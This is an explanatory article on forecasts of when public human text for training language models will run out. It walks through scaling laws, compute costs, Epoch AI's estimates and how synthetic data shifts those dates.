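# How Synthetic Data Changes Forecasts of Running Out of AI Training Data

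## Training data, compute and scaling laws: the basics

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their knowledge from text that people wrote, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but the supply of public human writing grows far more slowly than the demand for it. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, forecast that the largest training runs would use up the public stock some time between 2026 and 2032. It also described a possible solution, which is to have models generate training data. Whether that works, and how much it costs, depends on how text, computing power and model quality are related, which takes only a little arithmetic to describe.

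### Tokens, pretraining and loss

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words, or eight million books of 100,000 words each. Models split text differently, but their token counts are close enough that researchers measure datasets in tokens.

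In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training follows, using smaller, more targeted datasets to train the model to follow instructions, write working code or reason at length.

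Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half or 2.3 for one tenth. The loss is the average penalty, ideally over text the model has not seen. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Some researchers instead report bits per byte, a similar measure taken per byte of text rather than per token, so that they can compare models that split text into tokens differently.

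Forecasters rely on loss because it changes predictably, although low loss is not the same as usefulness. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

### What training costs and what generation costs

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

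C = 6ND

The factor of six comes from adding the compute for the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains that this pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass because it has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N FLOP, for a total of about 6N FLOP per token.

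The rule ignores the part of the computation that grows with the length of the passage, so it undercounts when passages are very long. It works well for ordinary training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count for six model sizes and found differences of at most 10%. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For these models, N in the rule is the number of active parameters.

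Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is now the size of the generating model. If that model is as large as the one being trained, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. Rewriting an existing document takes about two thirds as much compute as training on the new version, because the model must read the original first. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts generation compute this way. It adds that FLOP are a fair proxy for cost only when generation speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by moving data between chip and memory. This is usually the case with large batches and short passages.

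### The Chinchilla scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a big model on little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the resulting losses to a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for finite model size, and it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the penalty for finite data, and it shrinks as the model is trained on more tokens. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs. Data scarcity matters because the two penalties are added together, so a larger model does not reduce the data penalty.

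The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data points from a published plot and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had increased the error. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its Chinchilla model, which gave the law its name, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13, for a loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each, for a loss of 1.97. The difference in loss matters more than its size suggests, because 1.82 of each figure is E, which no developer can reduce. On MMLU, a test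 of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

### Why data grows with the square root of compute

With 6ND fixed, one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. The best split is the point where that trade no longer helps in either direction, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives an optimal N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and an optimal D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Since α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half, so parameters and tokens should each grow with the square root of compute. Their ratio stays roughly constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training that divides compute this way is called compute-optimal.

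With D = 20N, the compute formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives about 69 billion parameters (N) and about 1.4 trillion tokens (D), almost exactly matching Chinchilla. With a hundred times more compute, the best model has 690 billion parameters and is trained on 14 trillion tokens, ten times as much text.

Forecasts depend heavily on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that data should grow only as C^0.27, so a hundredfold increase in compute would need just 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller toward the end of a run. The earlier work had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

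The newer rule has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but showed that the ratio stays near 20 under each reading. It is still a rule of thumb, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found a lower ratio works best with higher-quality data.

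The same formula predicts the effect of a data shortage. If the data stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the size penalty shrinks toward zero but the data penalty remains, so the loss never gets below 1.89. Data is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage sets the limit, and more of anything else helps little.

### Overtraining and epochs

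Developers routinely use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run.

The corrected constants imply that a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss if it were trained on 2.6 times as many tokens, about 3.6 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but generating each token afterwards would take half as much. For a product with millions of users, the smaller model is clearly the better choice. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this argument to models that make many attempts at each question, where the compute used per attempt matters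 even more.

Overtraining uses up text faster. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a tracker of models that anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in such models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The table draws on Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, Hoffmann and colleagues (for Gopher), and the model card for the V4 series from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

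| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | about 650 |

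The last three rows are harder to compare with the ratio from Hoffmann and colleagues, who derived it from models that use every parameter on every token. The models in these rows are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Dividing DeepSeek-V3's training tokens by all 671 billion of its parameters gives a ratio of 22, close to the Chinchilla rule. How overtrained such a model is therefore depends on whether one counts all its parameters or only those used on each token. This choice doesn't affect the growth in the tokens column.

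An epoch is one pass over a dataset. Developers often repeat their best sources and use only part of the rest. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on Wikipedia for 3.4 epochs but on only about an eighth of the computer code in its dataset. The number of tokens used in training can therefore exceed the number in the dataset, and a forecast has to distinguish the two. Repetition makes a limited stock of data go further, but with diminishing returns. The Chinchilla law doesn't account for those diminishing returns because the runs used to fit it stayed within a single epoch overall, so its D is in effect a count of fresh tokens. For any other training data, the useful figure is effective data, which is the amount of fresh human data that would give the same result.

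### Synthetic data

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) defines synthetic data as text generated by existing models or automated pipelines. More broadly, the term also covers simulator output, such as recordings from a virtual robot. The model that produces the data is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the target model. The two may be the same size, or even the same model at different stages. For language models, synthetic data comes in three main forms.

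One way to make synthetic data is to have a model rewrite human documents. The model might turn a web page into an encyclopedia-style article or a set of questions and answers, taking the facts from the page but supplying its own wording. Developers do this at scale. NVIDIA, for example, made 2.1 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-3 Nano by running web documents through five different prompts, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of openly released models and their training data.

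Another method is to write new text from prompts. For instance, Kang and colleagues drew random keywords from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters on them, with definitions, worked examples and exercises. The model has no source document, so the content has to come from what it learned in training.

The remaining form of synthetic data consists of attempts at tasks that have been checked. A model tries to solve a math problem or repair a program, an automatic test or another model grades the result, and the developer trains on what passes. Reinforcement learning repeats this in a loop, using the grades to adjust the model directly before it makes its next attempts. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a pipeline that synthesizes tasks for AI agents on a large scale, followed by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Not everyone would count this as data.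 In *Back to the future*, a Stanford lecture, Hashimoto remarks with some surprise that people apply the term "synthetic data" to algorithms of this kind. It should still be counted, because the model trains on text that no person wrote and someone has to pay for the compute that produced it.

### Does generation remove the limit or put a price on it?

For most of the history of large language models, developers had more text than they had the compute to process. Hashimoto argues that compute has been growing much faster than data and that the field may be heading for a shortage of text instead. If so, generated data could help sustain progress in two ways. It might remove the constraint, so that the date when human text runs out hardly matters. Or it might let developers compensate for the shortage with extra compute, so that progress continues but each step takes more compute than the old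 scaling law implies.

Both answers assume that generated tokens add to effective data and continue to do so as their number grows. If their value levels off after the first few restatements of each document, human data remains the binding constraint and generating more tokens does not help. The problem is hardest for the developer of the strongest model, who has no better generator to use, while a smaller developer can train on a stronger model's output. Roberts and colleagues call this the data-limited setting, in which the stock of human text is fixed and the generator had less training compute than the model it is meant to improve. Using checked attempts avoids part of the difficulty because the checker supplies information that the generator lacked, but this works only for tasks that someone can check.

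Synthetic data could remove the constraint only if generating it also took much less compute than training. That requires generators much smaller than the target model, or datasets reused across many training runs, and in either case few discarded samples. Training data could then keep growing with the square root of compute, roughly as it would with an unlimited supply of web text.

Synthetic data would turn the data shortage into a demand for compute only if useful tokens could be generated but took a lot of compute to produce, because they needed a large generator, long chains of reasoning, or many failed attempts for each success. A developer that used as much compute to generate data as to train on it would have half its compute budget left for the training run. Even if every generated token were as good as a human-written one, the compute-optimal model would have about 30% fewer parameters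 and 30% fewer training tokens than if the developer already had the text and used the whole budget for training.

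## How the date of running out of human text is estimated

The forecast that public human text will run out between 2026 and 2032 compares two curves. One is the data stock, the total amount of human-made text that developers could train on, which grows slowly. The other is the size of the largest training datasets, which had been more than doubling every year. The forecast date is the year the curves cross. Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, released the first version of the forecast in 2022 and presented a heavily revised one in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The revision moved the central date from 2024 to 2028.

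### Counting the text on the web

The 2024 version starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. It multiplies four quantities:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte × growth since the count

Google does not publish the number of pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each occurs in RefinedWeb, a large dataset of cleaned web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from individual words are noisy, and their median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has only 75 billion unique addresses.

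Converting text to tokens adds little error, because common tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) produce about one token per 4.2 to 4.4 characters of English web text. Multiplying the number of pages by the tokens per page gives 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. At the median count of 250 billion pages, that is about 2,000 tokens a page, much of it probably clutter. A sample of 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb averaged only 621 to 653 tokens per page. At that length, 250 billion pages would hold about 160 trillion tokens.

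The web's growth is harder to estimate. The number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%, yet Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for a decade. Old pages may be vanishing about as fast as new ones appear, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Or Google may keep the index within a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages. The count may also miss much of the non-Western web. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while one observatory estimates that 20% of web content is. Correcting for that would multiply the estimate by at most 2.25.

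### From raw text to usable text

Most web text is poor training data because it is duplicated, garbled or spam. The 2024 model assumes that 10% to 40% of web text remains after filtering. Using 20%, the geometric mean of that range, leaves about 100 trillion tokens.

Developers can train on the same text for several epochs, so the model then multiplies the token count by a factor that Villalobos and colleagues put at between 2 and 5. With a midpoint of 3.2, the 100 trillion tokens become about 320 trillion, close to their published figure of 300 trillion. Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

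The well-known figure of 300 trillion tokens is therefore a measure of effective data. Only about a third of it is distinct text, and the rest is the added value of training on that text more than once. The multiplier for repetition may be too high for current models. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) estimates that repetition starts to hurt at about four epochs for ordinary models but at about two for mixtures of experts, which now dominate. A multiplier of 2 would reduce the effective stock to about 200 trillion tokens.

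The model leaves out several other large sources. The estimates in the table, all from Villalobos and colleagues, are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

| Source | Rough size in tokens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | Most of it is low quality |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | 760 trillion | Private, and split among rival companies |
| Instant messages | Over 1,000 trillion | Private, and of unknown quality |
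| Email | 625 trillion a year | Private, and mostly mass mailings |
| Images | A few hundred trillion | Uncertain value for a language model |
| Video | About 1,000 trillion | Uncertain value for a language model |
| Astronomy and genomics | About 1,000,000 trillion | Noisy and highly redundant |

The platform figure comes from dividing the text on each of four sites by that site's share of web traffic. The results range from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. The messaging figure is about a third too low because an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words was mistakenly converted to 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, it should be about 7.

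Villalobos and colleagues calculate that including text from closed platforms and messages would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, even though adding it to an upper estimate of the indexed web triples the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens. They also doubt that anyone could use this text, because doing so would violate privacy, carry legal risk and require many companies to share their data.

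### Projecting demand

The 2024 model projects the size of the largest training dataset in two ways. The simpler projection extends the historical trend. Datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and had reached about 10 trillion tokens.

The other projection starts from compute. A compute-optimal model has about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

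A forecast of training compute therefore implies a forecast of how much data training will use. If compute grows fivefold a year, data grows by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.24, a year. That is close to the historical trend, so the two methods give similar projections for the first few years and then diverge.

In the final forecast, half of the simulated futures follow each projection. This widens the range of dates, because developers' use of text might continue its past trend, or compute might determine how much they use. The size of the text stock is also uncertain, and the two uncertainties together give an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

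### Reproducing the 2028 date

The calculation of the median date starts with a stock of 320 trillion tokens in 2024. At about 6% growth a year, the stock reaches roughly 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) in 2028. The 6% rate is inferred from these two figures.

If demand for training data follows its historical trend, it grows from 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024 to 24 trillion at the start of 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. It passes 400 trillion in spring 2028.

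The compute projection arrives at the same place. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. The formula gives

D = √(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴

or 410 trillion tokens, for a model with about 20 trillion parameters.

Progress would continue past that date, because developers could keep building larger models with the same dataset, which is called undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could deliver gains equal to those from up to another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal scaling. This would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would continue at a slowing rate for three to six years before leveling off. They also expect that synthetic data and better data efficiency would probably get developers past the shortage.

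### How overtraining moves the date

The 2028 date assumes 20 tokens per parameter, and most developers now use far more. With k tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

D = √(kC/6)

Overtraining by a factor of five means k = 100, which multiplies the demand for data by the square root of five. A year of fivefold compute growth has the same effect, so the date moves one year earlier, to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 means k = 2,000 and ten times as much data. Compute growth would take 2.9 years to raise demand that much, so the date moves to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues report these dates for the two scenarios.

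Overtraining also lowers the amount of compute at which a training run would use the whole stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 400 trillion tokens is enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That falls to 10²⁸ FLOP with fivefold overtraining and to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with hundredfold overtraining.

The factors of 5 and 100 come from a small economic model. A developer with a fixed compute budget chooses the model size, the dataset size and a price per token to maximize

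I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

where I is the number of tokens sold, P is the price of each, and 2N and 6ND are the usual compute costs of generation and training. Sales rise with the model's quality and fall with its price, and two exponents determine how strongly. When sales respond only weakly to price, the best policy is close to the Chinchilla ratio. A stronger response to price makes fivefold overtraining optimal, because the savings from a smaller model let the developer charge less. If buyers are more sensitive still to both quality and price, the best amount of overtraining rises with scale and reaches about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

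Villalobos and colleagues chose these exponents to illustrate a range of behavior and did not estimate them from sales. The calculation shows that a profit-seeking developer could have good reason to overtrain by a factor of 100, but it gives no probability that one will.

### Why the 2022 version gave an earlier date

The first version had separate forecasts for high-quality and low-quality text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), Epoch AI's summary of that version, gave the headline dates as before 2026 for high-quality text and 2030 to 2050 for low-quality text. In the detailed results, the median date for high-quality text was 2024 under both demand projections.

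High-quality text meant text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, professional editing or upvotes from readers. To estimate how much there was, Villalobos and colleagues added up digitized books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public computer code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). Such sources made up 30% to 50% of the text in the training datasets of the time, and filtered web pages made up most of the rest. The researchers assumed those proportions would hold and arrived at a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

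The estimate assumed that the mix of sources in training data would stay fixed, so the supply of books, papers and code limited how much other text, including good web pages, could be counted. In 2023 the RefinedWeb paper showed that carefully filtered web text could match or beat curated collections, which removed the reason for fixed proportions. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this raised the estimated stock of text about fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text for several epochs raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

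Together the two changes increase the estimated stock 10- to 25-fold, which explains most of the rise from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a thirtyfold larger stock lasts 3.9 years longer, almost exactly the difference between the two median dates. The estimate of demand growth also rose, which on its own would make the date earlier. The 2022 version had datasets doubling every 15.8 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year, so with the larger stock it would have given a later date than the newer version did.

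Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the 2022 version's central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. The 2022 forecast was about right on when datasets would reach that size, but high-quality text did not run out at that point as predicted.

The earlier date was still being cited in April 2024. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index had used Epoch AI's projections to predict that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The study's leader told Quach that AI companies would not really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

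### Which inputs matter most

Because demand grows exponentially, even large errors in the estimated stock of text move the date only a little. If demand grows 2.24-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the date by about ten months, and multiplying it by ten delays it by less than three years. The table shows how changing each input to the 2028 calculation moves the date when the other inputs are held fixed.

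| Input | Value used | Alternatives | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion or 1.2 trillion | 1.1 years earlier or 1.9 later |
| Share of text that is usable | 20% | 10% or 40% | 0.9 years earlier or later |
| Multiplier for repetition | 3.2 | 2 or 5 | 0.6 years earlier or later |
| Yearly growth of datasets | 2.24-fold | 2.7-fold or 2-fold | 0.9 years earlier or 0.7 later |
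| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 100 or 2,000 | 1.0 or 2.9 years earlier |

Overtraining changes the date the most, and it can only make it earlier. Developers choose how much to overtrain for commercial reasons, so better measurements of the web would not show how much they will do it. The table understates the effect of the growth rate because it only covers growth of 2-fold to 2.7-fold a year. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, datasets would take nine years to grow from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens, and the date would move to 2033.

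Restrictions on crawling and the spread of AI-written pages both reduce the stock of usable human text, but by this calculation neither changes the date much. If website owners closed a quarter of all usable text to AI developers, the date would come about four months earlier, and if they closed half, about ten months earlier. The loss would be larger if the best sites were the most likely to block AI developers. Blocking crawlers doesn't remove text that developers have already downloaded, so newcomers lose more than established companies.

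AI-written pages mainly affect the growth term, since they add to the web without adding human text. If all of the growth assumed between 2024 and 2028 were AI-written, the stock of human text would stay at 320 trillion tokens instead of reaching 400 trillion, and the estimated date would be about three months earlier. The model does not include the cost of detecting and removing these pages.

### Checking the forecast against recent models

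Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* keeps the earlier estimate of the stock, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but raises the growth of datasets to 2.7-fold a year. It concludes that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, and elsewhere says before 2030, especially with overtraining. If datasets grew 2.7-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in early 2026 and the central estimate of 300 trillion in spring 2027. Running out before 2027 would therefore require a stock somewhat below the central estimate, or heavier overtraining.

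The same report's compute projections imply a later date. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. A compute-optimal run would use up the stock of human text at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that level in about 2029.

Several developers have since disclosed the size of their datasets. The table's figures for Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. The others come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (for GLM-5) and Kili Technology, which summarizes DeepSeek's report.

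| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 36 trillion | 1,640 |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 23 trillion | 720 |
| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | 6 trillion | 190 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | 1,310 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | About 30 trillion, including Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion | 950 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Over 32 trillion | 650 |

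Qwen3 was exactly on the trend of 2.4-fold growth per year. Alibaba released it about a year after Llama 3 and trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times Llama 3's 15 trillion. By spring 2026, training sets would have reached 86 trillion tokens on the same trend, or about 110 trillion at the new growth rate. The 2026 models in the table used about a third of that or less. None of the 27 recent models that Tramel plotted in February 2026 used more than 40 trillion.

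These totals also overstate how much human text the developers used. Repeated tokens should be counted, because the estimate of the stock already allows for repetition, but synthetic tokens and images should not. Trinity Large was trained on curated web text and synthetic data. The 15 trillion tokens that Moonshot AI added for Kimi K2.5 include both images and text. According to Tramel, Qwen3's data includes trillions of synthetic tokens, and synthetic data makes up about 30% of Nemotron-CC, an open dataset from NVIDIA, and about 40% of the data for Microsoft's Phi-4. If a third of a 32-trillion-token dataset were synthetic, the human part would be about 21 trillion tokens including repeats, or 7% of the effective stock.

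A lack of overtraining does not explain the shortfall. Qwen3 has 82 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to active parameters, close to the extreme scenario of 2024. Tramel fits a typical ratio of 614 tokens per active parameter, or 36 per total parameter. The active-parameter ratio is the right one for the demand formula because training compute depends on active parameters.

These models used relatively little compute. By the 6ND rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. If training compute grows fivefold a year and reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, it will be 2 × 10²⁷ in 2026, about 200 times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. A developer training with that much compute at 614 tokens per parameter would need 450 trillion tokens, which is more than the whole effective stock. A compute-optimal run of the same size would need 82 trillion.

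The forecast concerns the largest training runs, but the companies behind them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish their dataset sizes. The indirect evidence is mixed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. A compute-optimal run of that size needs 58 trillion tokens. In 2025, OpenAI broke the pattern by using less pretraining compute. However, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year.

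Both can be true if developers spend the extra compute on something other than training on more human text. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that a shift toward training on reasoning tasks, which needs less human data, could slow the growth of human datasets. Moonshot AI describes a similar shift among open models in its report on Kimi K3. According to GenAI Assembling's summary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, developers of open models moved quickly over the past two years on reinforcement learning and on compute used after deployment, but hardly increased model size or data. The compute projection doesn't apply to compute spent this way, because D = √(20C/6) holds only if C is spent on pretraining.

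Epoch AI has not published a replacement for its 2024 stock estimate. The June 2024 edition of its *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard included the estimate of 300 trillion tokens and the question of when training runs would use them all. The November 2026 edition gives neither a stock estimate nor a date. Growth within a single model family suggests how far the date could slip. Training datasets for the GLM models grew from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens in about seven months, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, datasets starting from DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens in 2026 would not reach 400 trillion until about 2033.

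## How forecasts count generated data

The 2028 date covers human text only. How synthetic data changes it depends on how a forecaster counts generated tokens. The forecaster can add them to the stock, like newly found web pages, or multiply the stock, on the view that a model can get several useful versions out of each human document. Both methods give a later date. A third method sets no limit on the amount of data but counts the FLOP needed to generate it, so there is no date when data runs out.

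### Adding generated text to the stock

Villalobos and colleagues leave the output of OpenAI's models out of their projection, even though they calculate that it comes to 36.5 trillion words a year, not far from their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. The calculation is based on the 100 billion words a day that the models were reportedly generating in early 2024. For comparison, they estimate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

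Including this output would hardly have changed the date when data is projected to run out. At 0.8 words per token, 36.5 trillion words a year is about 46 trillion tokens. Four years at that rate would add roughly 180 trillion tokens to the 400 trillion expected in 2028. With demand growing 2.24-fold a year, the larger stock would last about six months longer. This estimate favors synthetic data because it assumes that each generated token is worth as much as a token of effective human data. Output has surely grown since 2024, but it would have to grow about as fast as demand to keep postponing the date.

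A bigger problem is that the volume of generated text is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. A developer can double the count by running the same model on the same prompts again, but the second batch will mostly repeat the first. The figure of 100 billion words depended on how many people used ChatGPT and how long its answers were. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on model output over several rounds lost information about the original human text and produced increasingly uniform writing. Mixing in human text or using more varied data reduced the damage.

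Simply adding generated data to the total is easier to defend for mathematics, programming and games, where a checker can reject wrong answers. A word count does not show how much of the generated data can be checked this way.

### Multiplying the stock

Tramel describes synthetic data as "a multiplier on real data" and not yet a replacement for it. Forecasters already treat repeated text as a multiplier. Villalobos and colleagues based theirs on experiments in which the maximum gain was between 3-fold and 15-fold. They capped it at 5 because reaching 15 would take a very large number of wasteful passes over the data. A multiplier for rewriting would work the same way, and if it tripled the effective stock, the projected date of running out would move about 1.4 years later.

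This assumes that the multiplier stays the same however much text a developer generates. Tramel parodies the idea with a plan to run 5 trillion tokens through a prompt 100 times, for less than $100,000, to get enough text for a model with 15 trillion parameters. The plan would fail because the model soon learns nothing new from rewrites in the same format. Varied rewrites help for longer, so the multiplier depends on the method of rewriting as well as the stock.

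Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of about 3 for repetition, and rewriting reuses the same documents. Tramel cites a result from the developers of Kimi K2 in which training once on ten rewrites of a text worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite. Some of the benefit of rewriting therefore comes from replacing ordinary repetition, so a forecaster who multiplies by both factors will overestimate the stock.

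A multiplier makes even less sense for checked attempts at problems. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model using tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. That is a multiplier of around 100,000, but it reflects how many attempts DeepSeek chose to generate, so applying it to the whole web would make no sense.

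### Charging for generation

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much extra compute a developer would need if it had to generate its training data. The developer has a model spend more compute on each output to make it better than the model's usual work, then trains a new model on the results. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this inference-during-training.

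Suppose the generator has N parameters and the developer wants to train a target model with ten times as much compute. Under compute-optimal training, parameters grow with the square root of compute, so the target has √10 × N parameters, or about 3.2N. Training it takes 6 × √10 × N FLOP per token, or about 19N.

The generator's ordinary output would be too poor, since the target is supposed to be the better model. Epoch AI's solution is to let the generator reason step by step. It takes from earlier work the finding that such reasoning multiplies the cost of running a model by ten and improves its answers as much as ten times more training compute would. Generating one token normally takes 2N FLOP, so it now takes 20N. The generation overhead, meaning generation compute divided by training compute, is then

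(2 × N × 10) / (6 × √10 × N) = 20/19 ≈ 1.05

and the total is about twice what the same run would take with human text. For example, a generator with 100 billion parameters would write 6.3 trillion tokens for a target with 316 billion parameters. Generating them would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training on them 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The result depends on the size of the step. If a g-fold gain always takes g times as much inference compute, the overhead is √g/3, which rises from 1.05 for a tenfold step to 3.3 for a hundredfold one. Smaller steps therefore take less compute overall. Reaching a model with 100 times the generator's compute in two tenfold steps takes about half as much compute as doing it in one, even after counting the compute used to train the model in between. Large steps may not work at all. Epoch AI expects the benefit of extra inference compute to level off after a 10- to 100-fold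 increase on most tasks.

Several other assumptions are easy to vary. The table changes one at a time and keeps the tenfold step.

| Assumption | Generation overhead | Total compute, relative to training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| The developer also trains on the reasoning | 0.11 | 1.1 times |
| Only a third of the training tokens are synthetic | 0.35 | 1.4 times |
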